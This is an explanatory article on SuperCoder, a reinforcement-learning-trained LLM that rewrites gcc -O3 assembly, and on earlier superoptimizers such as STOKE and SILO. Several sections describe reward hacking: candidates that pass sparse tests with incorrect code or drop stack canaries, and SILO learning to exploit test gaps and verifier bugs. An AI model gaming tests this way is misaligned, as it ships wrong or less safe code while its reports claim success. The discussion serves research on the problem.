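# Training language models by reinforcement learning to produce x86 assembly faster than gcc -O3

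## What does it mean to beat gcc -O3?

In *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SuperCoder, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to rewrite the assembly that the C compiler gcc produces at -O3, its highest standard optimization level. SuperCoder's code passed every test for 95.0% of 200 programs kept out of training, and the average speed was 1.46 times that of gcc's output.

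Here, beating gcc -O3 means improving on its output rather than compiling C from scratch. SuperCoder receives a C program and gcc's assembly for it (the baseline), then proposes a replacement (the candidate). If the candidate fails a test or runs slower than the baseline, the researchers count the speedup as 1, because a user can keep the baseline. When they gave SuperCoder only the C source, none of its output compiled.

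### From C to assembly

A compiler translates a program from a language people write into instructions a processor executes. gcc first turns the C code into assembly, the human-readable form of those instructions, with one instruction per line. An assembler then converts the assembly into binary code, and a linker joins that code to the libraries it needs. The assembly here is for x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors.

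One of the examples in the paper is a function that counts the 1s in the binary form of a number. With the names changed, it looks like this in C:

```c
int ones(unsigned long x) {
    int n = 0;
    while (x > 0) { n += x & 1; x >>= 1; }
    return n;
}
```

Each trip round the loop adds the lowest bit of x to n and then shifts x one place to the right, which discards that bit. For x = 5, binary 101, the loop adds 1, 0 and 1 and returns 2. gcc -O3 keeps the loop and produces the following, with comments added after the # signs:

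```
        xorl  %eax, %eax    # n = 0
        testq %rdi, %rdi    # is x zero?
        je    .L2           # if so, jump to .L2
.L1:    movq  %rdi, %rdx    # copy x
        andl  $1, %edx      # keep only the copy's lowest bit
        addq  %rdx, %rax    # add it to n
        shrq  $1, %rdi      # shift x right by one place
        jne   .L1           # if x is not yet zero, go round again
        retq                # return n
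.L2:    retq
```

Names that start with a percent sign are registers, which are 64-bit storage cells inside the processor. There are sixteen for general use, and reading one is much faster than fetching a value from memory. %eax is the lower half of %rax. gcc writes the source before the destination, so `addq %rdx, %rax` adds the first register to the second.

The processor runs the instructions in order until it reaches a branch. `testq` and `shrq` both set a flag that records whether their result was zero. `je` jumps to a label if the result was zero, and `jne` jumps if it was not. A loop is a branch back to an earlier instruction. Each pass through this loop takes five instructions, so a number whose top bit is 1 needs 64 passes, or 324 instructions in all. Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model that Wei and colleagues also tried, replaced everything before the return with a single instruction,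 `popcnt`, which counts the 1 bits in hardware.

In the listing, x arrives in %rdi and the answer is returned in %rax because of the calling convention, the rules on registers and stack that let separately compiled functions call one another. On Linux, the first argument goes in %rdi, the second in %rsi, and the result in %rax. Some other registers must hold the same values after a call as before it. A function that breaks this last rule can return the right answer and still overwrite values its caller needs.

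The stack is a region of memory for values that are not kept in registers, and the stack pointer, %rsp, holds the address of its top. A `call` instruction puts the address of the next instruction on the stack and jumps to the function. When the function finishes, `ret` takes that address off the stack and jumps to it. A function that needs stack space subtracts from %rsp at the start and adds the same amount back before it returns. If the amounts differ, `ret` uses the wrong value as the return address, and the program usually crashes.

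It is easy to misjudge whether a rewrite is correct when looking at only a few instructions. *sail-x86* (2026), a formal description of x86-64 that a program can use to check rewrites, includes a case in which a language model shortened a stretch of code and treated the stack pointer as no longer needed. The model was right about that stretch, but the code after it still depended on the value.

gcc's output may also contain a stack canary. This is a secret value that a function places on the stack when it starts and compares with the original just before it returns. A write past the end of an array on the stack tends to overwrite the canary on its way to the return address, so a changed value betrays the overflow and the program stops. The comparison takes a few instructions, and in a run without an overflow it has no effect on what the program prints.

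### What -O3 promises

Without any option, gcc hardly optimizes at all. *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, a guide by compiler developers at SUSE and engineers at AMD, describes the levels above that default as preset selections from about a hundred separate options. It usually recommends -O2, and suggests -O3 for computation-heavy projects that are either small or an important part of the workload. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, -O3 turns on everything in -O2 and thirteen more options, most of which reshape loops. For example, one swaps the order of two nested loops, and another moves a test out of a loop if its outcome never changes there. The selection of options varies from release to release and sometimes with the target machine, according to GCC's *Optimization Levels*.

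gcc optimizes a program in passes, each of which goes through one of the compiler's internal forms of the program and rewrites the parts that its rule covers. GCC's *Passes and Files of the Compiler* explains that a pass manager runs the passes in an order set in a single file. Dead code elimination, for instance, runs several times and deletes statements that have no side effects and whose results are unused. Other passes rely on estimates. For example, gcc uses rules of thumb to decide which functions are worth inlining, which means copying a function's body to the place where it is called.

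gcc -O3 never runs two versions of a program to pick the faster one. The order of its optimization passes also affects how fast the compiled code is, since one pass can destroy a pattern that a later one would have matched. Compiler writers call this the phase ordering problem, and Wei and colleagues cite it as a reason why compilers miss possible speedups.

gcc does have a mode that measures. In profile-guided optimization, a developer compiles the program, runs it on sample inputs, and compiles it again with a record of which parts ran most. Jambor and colleagues combined this with link-time optimization, which lets the compiler work across source files, and gained 15.6% on a standard suite of integer benchmarks. They measured that gain at -O2, so it does not carry over directly, but -O3 alone includes neither technique. It is not the most that gcc can do.

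Compiler bugs aside, -O3 guarantees that optimization won't change a program's behavior. Each optimization rule must be valid in every program where its pattern appears, so a compiler is far more conservative than someone tuning one program by hand. The guarantee covers only programs without undefined behavior, meaning actions for which the C standard sets no requirement. For example, gcc's loop optimizer assumes that no loop reads outside an array.

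No compiler can guarantee the best possible program. If a compiler always produced the smallest program with a given behavior, it would reduce any program that runs forever and prints nothing to a single instruction that jumps to itself. Anyone could then find out whether a program that prints nothing ever stops by compiling it and looking at the result, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine this.

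A more practical restriction is that gcc, at every optimization level, assumes by default that the program should run on a wide variety of processors, including fairly old ones (Jambor et al.). The -march option determines which instructions gcc may use. The -mtune option determines which processor's timing gcc favors, without allowing more instructions. If the user names no processor with either option, gcc uses generic tuning (MaskRay, 2022).

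The bit-counting example shows how much this can matter. GCC's *x86 Options* lists only a few old instruction extensions for the plain x86-64 target, and `popcnt` is not among them, although Intel's chips have had it since Nehalem in 2008. With the plain target, gcc cannot use `popcnt` however well it analyzes the loop, because the program would crash on an older machine. It could use `popcnt` with -march=native, which permits everything the local processor supports.

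Even gcc's default target depends on who built the compiler. Wakely (2012), in a reply on gcc's help list titled *Which -march option to use for a generic 64-bit cpu?*, says that code compiled without -march runs on any x86-64 machine. SUSE's gcc 15 targets a somewhat newer instruction set, which does include `popcnt`. Wei and colleagues describe their baseline as gcc -O3 output but don't state the compiler's version or target processor, so it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4 found an optimization that gcc missed or used an instruction that gcc's settings ruled out.

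### Superoptimization and equivalence

An alternative to applying fixed rules is superoptimization, which *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) defines as the search for an equivalent but better version of a given piece of code, usually with a solver or formal check to validate the result. Alexia Massalin coined the term in 1987, when "optimization" already meant mere improvement.

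A search can find optimizations that nobody has written a rule for. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012) describes a 128-bit multiplication that gcc -O3 carried out as four 64-bit ones. Random search found a single hardware instruction for the job. But the number of possible programs is very large. The finished code in that example has 11 instructions, and x86-64 offered nearly 400 kinds to choose from, which makes about 400^11, or 4 × 10^28, sequences, even ignoring the choice of registers. A trained language model proposes a whole program at once and skips nearly all of these sequences. Wei and colleagues call their model a superoptimizer in this sense.

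The demanding word in the definition is "equivalent". Let P be the baseline, P′ the candidate and X the set of all allowed inputs. The two programs are equivalent if

P(x) = P′(x) for every x in X.

A test-only check is much weaker. It takes a finite list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ with expected outputs y₁, …, yₙ and accepts the candidate if P′(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. In the SuperCoder data, n is about nine. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) treats the two checks as alternative ways to score a rewrite, where the stronger check is exact and the test-only check is approximate.

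A candidate for the bit counter can pass every test and still be wrong. For whole numbers, the count of 1s in x equals x − ⌊x/2⌋ − ⌊x/4⌋ − ⌊x/8⌋ and so on, where the brackets mean rounding down. A candidate that computes only the first three terms needs no loop, just two shifts and two subtractions. It is correct for every x from 0 to 7, but at x = 8 it returns 2 instead of 1. It would pass a test set with no number above 7, and for an input such as 7 it would take far fewer instructions than gcc's loop.

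Testing all 2^64 inputs to this function would take about 585 years at a billion per second. For programs in general, equivalence is undecidable, which means no procedure can correctly determine whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair.

The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can always tell whether a program halts. For any program M and fixed input, we can write two programs, A and B. A prints 0 and stops. B runs M on that input, discards M's output, and then prints 0 and stops. B behaves identically to A if M halts, but never prints anything if M runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether two programs are equivalent would therefore also tell whether M halts, so no such procedure exists.

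Undecidability means that no checker can settle equivalence for every pair of programs, but a person or a solver can still prove many pairs equivalent. The loop and the `popcnt` version are probably one such pair, on a processor that has the instruction. Equivalence is also computable in principle on a real computer, because its memory is finite, but there are too many possible memory states for this to help. Wei and colleagues cite undecidability as their reason for using tests, but it doesn't rule out other methods for the pairs that can be proved.

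### Policy, reward and reward hacking

SuperCoder was trained with reinforcement learning rather than on worked examples of fast assembly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a separate program gives it a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The policy is the model's way of choosing an output for a given input. For a language model, it is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Here the input is a C program with its baseline, and the output is a candidate. The reward is the measured speedup if the candidate passes all its tests, and zero otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward.

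That reward does not require equivalence, so a model can end up reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The model need not intend this. If it happens to produce the three-term bit counter and the tests stop at 7, the candidate scores well, and training makes similar outputs more likely, just as it would for a sound improvement.

The prompt does not include the test cases, so the model cannot copy the expected answers from it. But training can still favor habits that tend to increase reward across thousands of programs, such as assuming that inputs are small or leaving out checks that ordinary inputs never trigger.

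gcc -O3 is a difficult reference because the compiler has to meet a stricter standard than the model. gcc has to preserve a program's behavior on every allowed input and every processor in its target range. The model's assembly only has to match about nine outputs on one machine and run faster. It may do so by using a better instruction or one that older processors lack, by omitting the stack canary, or by giving wrong answers on untested inputs. Timing and testing the code don't distinguish these cases, so the 1.46 average speedup could include any mixture of them.

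## How did earlier superoptimizers check that a rewrite was correct?

Before SuperCoder, superoptimizers usually checked candidate rewrites in two stages. They first ran each candidate on a few inputs, which takes microseconds and eliminates nearly all the incorrect candidates. Then they tried to prove that the remaining candidates were equivalent to the original code. A proof is slow, but it also covers untested inputs.

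### Exhaustive search

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) started from a short function in machine code for the Motorola 68020 processor. It tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, until one matched the function. The first match was therefore the shortest program possible with the permitted instructions.

Massalin's superoptimizer at first compared programs by proof, expressing each program's output as a logical formula of its input and checking whether the two formulas agreed. It could compare about 40 programs a second, enough to find replacements of up to three instructions. Massalin then added a quick test before the proof, using inputs chosen by hand to expose wrong programs early. For a function that returns the sign of a number, the first inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. This raised the rate to 50,000 programs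 a second, and the search reached 12 instructions in several hours.

Massalin intended to use the proof only on the few programs that passed the tests, but for most programs of interest the formulas did not fit in memory. Massalin therefore switched the proof off and read the surviving programs, which was manageable because each had only 4 to 13 instructions, and reported never finding an incorrect one. This is not very surprising, because a program of four instructions has little room for special cases that would make it match the original on 2,000 inputs and fail on others.

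### STOKE

STOKE, the tool Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken describe in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, went back to using a proof to check that a rewrite was correct. It optimizes x86-64 code, but only the stretches of a function that contain no loops.

The user supplies the original code, compiled with optimization off, and marks which inputs are legal. STOKE generates 32 random test inputs by default, runs the original on them, and records what it leaves in registers and memory. The search then goes like this:

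1. Take a candidate with 50 slots, each of which holds one instruction or nothing.
2. Make a random edit. About half the edits change an operand, meaning a register or constant that an instruction works on. The rest change the operation, swap two instructions, or replace a whole instruction.
3. Run the edited candidate on the tests and compute its cost.
4. Keep or undo the edit, by a random rule that favors low costs.
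5. Repeat until the time is up.

The cost has three parts:

cost = wrong bits + error penalties + estimated running time

STOKE counts the bits in which the candidate's results differ from the original's, added up over all tests. Only registers and memory that later code will read count as results. It adds penalties for invalid memory accesses, floating-point exceptions and reads of undefined values. It estimates running time by adding up the typical latency of each instruction, because timing every candidate would take too long.

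Counting wrong bits lets the search favor rewrites that are closer to correct. If the right answer is 1111 in binary, 0111 counts as one error and 0000 as four, whereas a yes-or-no check would treat both as failures. STOKE also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong register, minus a small penalty. Without this credit, the search for the 128-bit multiplication code did little better than random guessing in the same time.

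If the search accepted only improvements, it would soon get stuck at a candidate that every single edit makes worse. So STOKE accepts some harmful edits. Let c be the current cost, c\* the cost after the edit, and p a random number between 0 and 1. STOKE keeps the edit if

c\* < c − ln(p)/β, with β = 0.1.

Since p is below 1, −ln(p) is positive, so STOKE accepts any edit that lowers the cost. It accepts an edit that raises the cost by d with probability e^(−0.1d), which is about 90% for one extra wrong bit, 37% for ten, and less than 1% for fifty. Drawing p before the tests fixes the highest acceptable cost in advance, so STOKE can save time by stopping the tests as soon as a candidate exceeds that limit.

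STOKE searches in two phases. Synthesis starts from random instructions and looks for any correct program, regardless of speed. Optimization starts from the original program and any that synthesis found, and scores candidates on both correctness and speed. An early version without synthesis could turn unoptimized code into something like gcc -O3's output, but it rarely matched expert assembly. To reach a different algorithm, it had to build the new code next to the old, with the score getting worse at each step, and delete the old code only at the end.

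When a candidate passes every test, STOKE sends it to a validator, which translates the candidate and the original into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The solver searches for a starting state of the registers and memory from which the two programs produce different results. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns the state as a counterexample, and STOKE adds it to the tests.

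If no test input exceeds 7, the three-term bit counter from earlier has no wrong bits. A solver comparing it with `popcnt` could return x = 8, for which the counter gives 10 in binary instead of 01. Adding 8 to the tests exposes these two wrong bits, so the search penalizes the counter and moves toward other candidates. In practice, STOKE needed few counterexamples before candidates that passed the tests usually passed the proof too.

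STOKE ran tests before the validator because they were much faster. On its benchmarks, the emulator ran nearly 500,000 tests a second, while the validator could handle well under 100 candidates a second. The validator also needed simplifications, such as treating 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that gives equal results for equal inputs, because the solver could not handle two or more real multiplications.

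The benchmarks were small. Twenty-five came from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for manipulating bits. One of them cycles through three values, and STOKE cut it from 41 lines of unoptimized assembly to five. STOKE's largest success was the 128-bit multiplication, where it replaced 116 lines of unoptimized code from the OpenSSL cryptography library with 11 instructions. The new code ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc -O3's version and slightly faster than OpenSSL's handwritten assembly.

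STOKE matched gcc -O3 on nearly all the benchmarks and beat it on several. Synthesis failed on three of the 25 bit-manipulation functions. In each, a simple wrong program, such as one that always returns zero, gets almost every bit right, so the cost function doesn't guide the search toward the correct one. STOKE's code was also slower than gcc's on a loop that walks through a linked list. gcc kept a pointer in a register for the whole loop, but STOKE could optimize only the loop's body and left the pointer in memory.

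### Longer code and loops

*Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) introduced LENS, an exhaustive search algorithm that groups instruction sequences that behave identically on the tests so far and explores each group once. A solver checks the programs that pass all the tests, first on a simplified machine with narrower registers and then at full width. When the solver returns a counterexample, LENS applies it as a new test only to the programs that passed all the old ones, instead of restarting the search as earlier tools of this kind did. LENS also searches both forward from the inputs and backward from the desired outputs.

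On its own, LENS could find ARM programs of up to five instructions. To handle longer code, the researchers moved a window along it and replaced one piece at a time. The solver had to prove each replacement correct only for the values that the surrounding code could produce. With this method, they could find programs of up to 16 ARM instructions within ten minutes.

The researchers then combined this search with a random search like STOKE's and a third method based on a solver. The combination found the best known program in every run for 29 of 32 benchmarks, compared with 23 for the exhaustive search alone and 9 to 16 for existing superoptimizers. Some results were up to 82% faster than gcc -O3's code, but none of the programs contained loops or branches.

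Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues (2015), in *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization*, looked for faster code by requiring a rewrite to match the original only under a stated condition on the inputs, and they proved equivalence under that condition. The method handled x86 code with loops, and the results often ran several times as fast as a production compiler's. By this standard, the three-term bit counter is a correct rewrite when x ≤ 7, and a programmer who knows that x never exceeds 7 could use it safely. A test-only check may accept the same code without identifying that condition.

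Rewrites of loops are hard to prove correct because the number of iterations can depend on the input. A bounded proof covers only executions up to a fixed number of iterations. In *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (2017), Churchill, Sharma and colleagues used bounded proofs to guide the search, but accepted a rewrite only after a full proof. Native Client was a system in the Chrome browser for running untrusted machine code safely. They optimized 13 string functions from its C library and proved every rewrite correct. The rewrites were on average 25% faster than the versions Google shipped.

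A full proof has to connect two loops that may run different numbers of times. *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two functions that flip every bit in an array. The first handles one element per pass, while the second handles two, after dealing with one element separately if the length is odd. For five elements, the first function's loop makes five passes and the second's makes two.

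Their method runs both functions on test inputs and looks for moments when the two have reached the same place in the array. From these it guesses a relation that holds at every such moment: both functions have flipped the same elements and have the same number left. A solver then proves three things:

- The relation holds when the fast loop begins.
- If it holds before two passes of the simple loop and one of the fast loop, it holds afterwards.
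- Both loops stop at the same point, with identical arrays.

The method uses tests both to filter candidates and to guess a pattern that the solver then tries to prove. The proof is by induction, so it shows that the functions agree for arrays of any length. If no guess leads to a proof, the method returns "unknown". Churchill, Padon and colleagues used it on 56 loops that compilers had rewritten to process several elements at once. They also verified the GNU C library's hand-optimized `strlen`, which measures the length of a string.

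### SILO

The closest forerunner of SuperCoder is SILO, a small neural network that Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs*. It reads a function's unoptimized x86-64 assembly and writes a faster version. The researchers collected 1.61 million C functions from GitHub and kept 25,141, some of which contained loops. They dropped trivial functions, functions they couldn't generate tests for, and functions on which their analysis ran out of time, so the dataset contains only real code that their checking tools could handle.

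The network first learned to reproduce gcc -O3's output, then proposed its own versions. If a version passed the correctness checks and had a lower estimated cost than gcc's code, it replaced gcc's code in the training data, and the network learned to imitate it.

The researchers then had SILO propose ten candidates for each of 3,129 functions not used in training. For 5.9% of the functions, at least one candidate was correct and faster than the output of gcc 10.3 at -O3. The figure was 0.9% for a plain policy gradient method, which adjusts the network after each sample according to that sample's score. Shypula and colleagues think this method had too little to learn from, because fewer than one in 1,000 of its samples was an improvement.

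These wins are estimates based on instruction latencies for an Intel Haswell processor. In one example, SILO shortened a function from eight instructions to six by subtracting 1 from a value directly in memory. But the new version then has to read back the value it just wrote, and a sum of latencies may miss that delay.

Shypula and colleagues accepted a rewrite as correct only if it passed its tests and two verifiers built on an SMT solver, one from the STOKE project and the other from Churchill, Padon and colleagues. The proofs covered at most four passes of any loop and had a 150-second limit. Shypula and colleagues also read the accepted rewrites themselves, because during development they had seen candidates that exploited gaps in the tests or errors in the verifiers' model of the processor.

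Tests and verifiers together accepted an improvement for 8.3% of the functions, but only 5.9% held up when people read the code. The automatic checks were therefore wrong for nearly three in ten of the functions they had passed.

Most of the false acceptances followed one pattern, in which the candidate deleted a branch of the program. A function named `smtp_is_end` checks whether a piece of text starts with a period followed by a line break, which marks the end of a message in the email protocol SMTP. SILO reduced it to this, with comments added:

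```
      xorl %eax, %eax      # answer = 0
      cmpb $0x2e, (%rdi)   # is the first character a period?
      je   .L1             # if so, jump to .L1
.L1:  retq                 # return the answer
```

The code that examined the second character is gone. The jump goes to the next line, which the processor would have reached anyway, so the function always returns 0. Tests can easily miss this error. If the characters were uniformly random bytes, only one input in 32,768 would start with a period followed by a line-break character.

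Both verifiers nevertheless declared the two versions equivalent. When the researchers removed the useless jump, both correctly found that the versions differed. The error was apparently in how the verifiers handled branches, and a proof of equivalence can be wrong whenever the verifier models the processor incorrectly.

Training made the problem worse, because whenever the verifiers wrongly accepted a candidate, that candidate replaced gcc's correct code as an example to imitate. SILO learned to apply the exploits to new functions, while the policy gradient model, which found few rewrites of any kind, did not.

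Shypula and colleagues do not report how many candidates passed the tests and then failed the verifiers. Their results show that some errors pass both tests and bounded proofs, but not how many more would have passed tests alone.

### AlphaDev

AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used reinforcement learning to build short sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time. The reward depended on whether the routine sorted its test inputs correctly and how fast it was.

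Sorting a fixed number of values is one of the few tasks where a modest set of tests can prove a routine correct. If a routine only compares values and moves them around, its behavior depends only on their order. Three values can be in 13 different orders, counting ties, and five values in 541, so one test for each order covers all possible inputs. Most programs also do arithmetic on their inputs, so this method doesn't work for them.

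### Why SuperCoder's authors gave up the proof

Alex Aiken worked on STOKE, the loop superoptimizers from 2015 and 2017, and the 2019 verifier. He is also an author of the SuperCoder paper, which uses no proof. Another version of that paper, *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), argues that formal verification had restricted earlier methods to small programs without loops. It aims to optimize general programs, and those it uses average 130 lines of assembly and include loops, whereas it describes the usual superoptimization datasets as examples of 2 to 15 instructions.

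That account overstates the limit. Aiken's own work from 2015 to 2019 proved rewrites of loops correct, and SILO's dataset had thousands of real functions, including some with loops. But the loop proofs covered single functions and short, heavily used routines. SuperCoder's data consist of complete programs from programming competitions, which read input and print an answer. A verifier would need a model of the library functions for input and output. With SILO's limit of four passes, it could also establish little about a program that loops over a list of a hundred numbers.

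Verification time is also an obstacle during training. SuperCoder's training set has 7,872 programs. If a verifier took SILO's full 150 seconds to check one candidate for each, it would need nearly two weeks of processor time, and training needs many candidates per program. Checking candidates had already slowed down SILO's training, and SILO spread the work over parallel processes.

These difficulties are much smaller for a finished model. STOKE ran its validator only on candidates that had passed every test, and SuperCoder's evaluation has only 200 programs. Even a verifier that often returned "unknown" could have confirmed some of the rewrites or found counterexamples to others. Wei and colleagues present their test-only method as a complement to safer approaches that choose among a compiler's own transformations.

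## How is a language model trained to speed up assembly?

SuperCoder's training runs for about 492 rounds. In each round, the model writes assembly for 16 C programs, the assembly is scored, and the model is adjusted based on the scores. The model has no examples of fast assembly to copy, so it has to produce improvements by chance before training can make them more common.

STOKE started a new search for every program it optimized. SuperCoder searches during training, and the finished model writes a replacement in one attempt.

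### The programs and their tests

Wei and colleagues took 7,872 C programs for training and 200 for evaluation from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions with more than 8 million in C and C++. On average, the C source has 22 lines and the baseline assembly has about 130.

The researchers chose the programs that sped up most when compiled at -O3 instead of -O0, which leaves optimization off. Wei (2026) gives two reasons for this choice in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work. Large gains suggest that a program has complex logic, and they make the task harder because the model starts from code that gcc has already improved a lot. On average, the evaluation programs run 2.65 times as fast at -O3 as at -O0.

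Leaving out programs that run equally fast at -O0 and -O3 probably has a practical benefit too. Such programs are likely to spend most of their time starting up, reading input and printing. Better assembly can't reduce that time much, so their reward would be mostly timing noise. The drawback is that the selected programs are not typical of CodeNet, although SuperCoder also did well on 200 programs later drawn at random.

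CodeNet has no test inputs for some of its problems, so Wei and colleagues took their test inputs from AlphaCode, an earlier project on contest programming. They discarded AlphaCode's expected outputs and instead recorded what each submission printed when run on the inputs, because many CodeNet submissions are wrong answers to the contest problem and even accepted ones do not reliably pass every test.

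A candidate is therefore correct if its output matches the submission's. If the submission prints a wrong sum, the candidate must print the same wrong sum to pass the test. This is the right standard for an optimizer, since gcc would also preserve the bug.

CodeNet contains many submissions to the same contest problem. Wei and colleagues describe splitting the data by program but don't mention splitting it by problem, so an evaluation program may solve a problem that also appears in the training set, perhaps with very similar code. The tests would still fairly check the candidate assembly, but the results would be weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar programs.

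### The prompt

The prompt contains only the C source, the baseline and instructions to write highly optimized x86-64 assembly between markers, with no comments or other text. The model can't plan a rewrite or reason about it in words, so it has to do any analysis while it writes the assembly.

The prompt and the answer are each limited to 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At roughly ten tokens per line, 130 lines of assembly take up about 1,300 tokens, and the prompt must also hold the C source. These limits leave little room for programs much longer than average.

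### The reward

A script extracts the assembly from the model's answer, assembles and links it, and runs the program on the tests. If the program passes every test, the main reward is its speedup (baseline time / program time), and otherwise it is 0.

Wei and colleagues also tried an alternative that gives partial credit:

- −1 if the candidate does not assemble,
- the fraction of tests passed if it assembles but fails at least one,
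- 1 + α × (baseline time / candidate time) if it passes every test.

Here α is a constant that sets how much speed counts, and the researchers report trying 5 and 10. Suppose a baseline takes 2.0 ms and has nine tests. Five possible candidates would score as follows, with the last column showing what each adds to the average speedup that the researchers report:

| Candidate | Main reward | Alternative, α = 5 | Reported speedup |
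|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, 1.6 ms | 1.25 | 7.25 | 1.25 |
| Copies the baseline, 2.0 ms | 1.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes all tests, 2.5 ms | 0.80 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Passes 8 of 9 tests | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Does not assemble | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |

The model can always earn a reward of 1, within timing noise, by copying the baseline from the prompt. A correct program that runs slower than the baseline still earns a reward, 0.80 in this case, but the reported average counts it as 1.

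The reward and the reported average differ more in how they treat failures. A failed rewrite earns a reward of 0, so a rewrite that has probability p of passing and would run s times as fast as the baseline has an expected reward of p × s. Copying earns 1, so the rewrite is worth trying only if p × s is above 1. For example, a rewrite that would be 1.25 times as fast needs a better than 80% chance of being correct. The reported average counts a failure as 1, so any attempt at a speedup looks at least as good as copying.

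The model that Wei and colleagues started from passed the tests on 61.4% of the evaluation programs, with a reported average speedup of 1.10. That average counts the 38.6% that failed as 1, while the reward counts them as 0, so the model's average reward across all the programs was at most 1.10 − 0.386, or about 0.71. Copying every baseline would have earned 1. Early training can therefore raise the reward a good deal just by teaching the model not to break programs. The same calculation gives at most 1.41 for the finished SuperCoder, so it had gone well beyond copying.

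### Why one step is enough

Reinforcement learning often deals with long chains of decisions, as in chess, where a move changes the position that the player faces next. The algorithm then has to work out which of many moves led to the win. Wei and colleagues use a simpler setup called a contextual bandit, in which the model sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. Here the situation is a program with its baseline and tests, and the action is the entire candidate. The average reward that training tries to maximize is then

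E[r(s, a)], with s drawn from the programs and a from the policy's answers to s.

One step is enough because what the model writes for one program doesn't affect which program comes next, and because SuperCoder's assembly has no score until it is complete. STOKE, by contrast, could score a program after every edit.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a single wrong register can break an otherwise correct 130-line program. The reward doesn't show which line was at fault. Training can isolate the cause only statistically, over many candidates, because patterns that tend to break programs appear more often in those that score 0.

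### PPO

Wei and colleagues trained SuperCoder with PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization. PPO first asks whether a reward was better or worse than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. The difference is the advantage:

A = reward − predicted reward.

If the critic predicts 0.7 for a program, a candidate that earns 1.25 has an advantage of +0.55 and one that fails has −0.7. The slower candidate from the table, which earns 0.80, has +0.1, so early in training PPO makes such candidates slightly more likely. Later, when the critic predicts 1.4, the same slow candidate has an advantage of −0.6 and a copy of the baseline has −0.4. Rewarding slow but correct code therefore does little harm once most candidates earn more.

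PPO then changes the model to make candidates with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to a candidate, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip replaces a ρ outside the range with the nearest end of it. SuperCoder's ε is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For A = +0.55, the expression grows until the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as before and then stays at 0.66. For A = −0.7, it stops improving once the candidate's probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. The formula removes any benefit from moving further on the evidence of one batch. This is useful because a candidate may owe its score to luck, and because a language model can deteriorate quickly if its probabilities change too much at once.

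With SuperCoder's settings, however, the clip probably never had any effect. A limit on ρ matters only if the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch of candidates, so that the model drifts away from the version that generated them. Wei and colleagues used batches of 16 programs and updated on all 16 together. One pass through 7,872 programs gives 492 batches, and they report about 492 updates, or one per batch. At each update, the model is therefore still the one that generated the candidates, and ρ is 1. The low learning rate and a separate cap on the size of each update's gradient kept the steps small.

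### GRPO

The researchers also trained a version with GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has no critic. For each program the model writes several candidates, five in this case, and the algorithm compares them with one another. In the standard form, a candidate's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The five candidates in the table, treated as one group, have main rewards of 1.25, 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.52. The fastest candidate has an advantage of +1.24, the copy +0.75, the slow program +0.37, and the two failures −1.18 each.

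The comparison gives no information if all five rewards are equal, which mostly happens when all five candidates fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to contest problems from scratch, and found that 40 to 50% of groups could have equal rewards early in training. SuperCoder's starting model was much less likely to produce such groups. If every candidate had a 61.4% chance of passing, only about 1% of groups of five would have no passing candidate. The real share must be higher, because some programs are harder than others.

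Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify timing noise. Suppose all five candidates are copies of the baseline, and small variations in timing give them rewards of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. The copy with the highest reward then gets an advantage of +1.41, more than the +1.24 for a real speedup of 1.25 in the mixed group. Chambon and colleagues dropped the division partly for this reason. Wei and colleagues don't mention dropping it, but their GRPO model performed about as well as their PPO model.

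### Model, hardware and amount of training

The starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general model for code. Wei and colleagues chose it because it already passed the tests fairly often and left a lot of room for faster code. They deliberately avoided models built for compiler work, so that the method would not depend on one. These are the PPO settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Passes through the training programs | 1 |
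| Programs per batch | 16 |
| Updates | about 492 |
| Learning rate, model | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate, critic | 0.00001 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.5 |
| Hardware | one machine with four A100 GPUs |

The critic started as a copy of the same Qwen model. Chambon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which means the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would favor likely tokens more strongly, so a token twice as likely as another would become four times as likely. More candidates would be correct, but unusual rewrites would be rarer, and training can only reinforce what the model writes.

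The training was small in scale. It used each of the 7,872 programs once, with apparently one scored candidate per program for PPO and five for GRPO, or 39,360 in total for GRPO. By comparison, Chambon and colleagues trained a model of the same size for 10,000 updates, using 64 newer GPUs for about a day.

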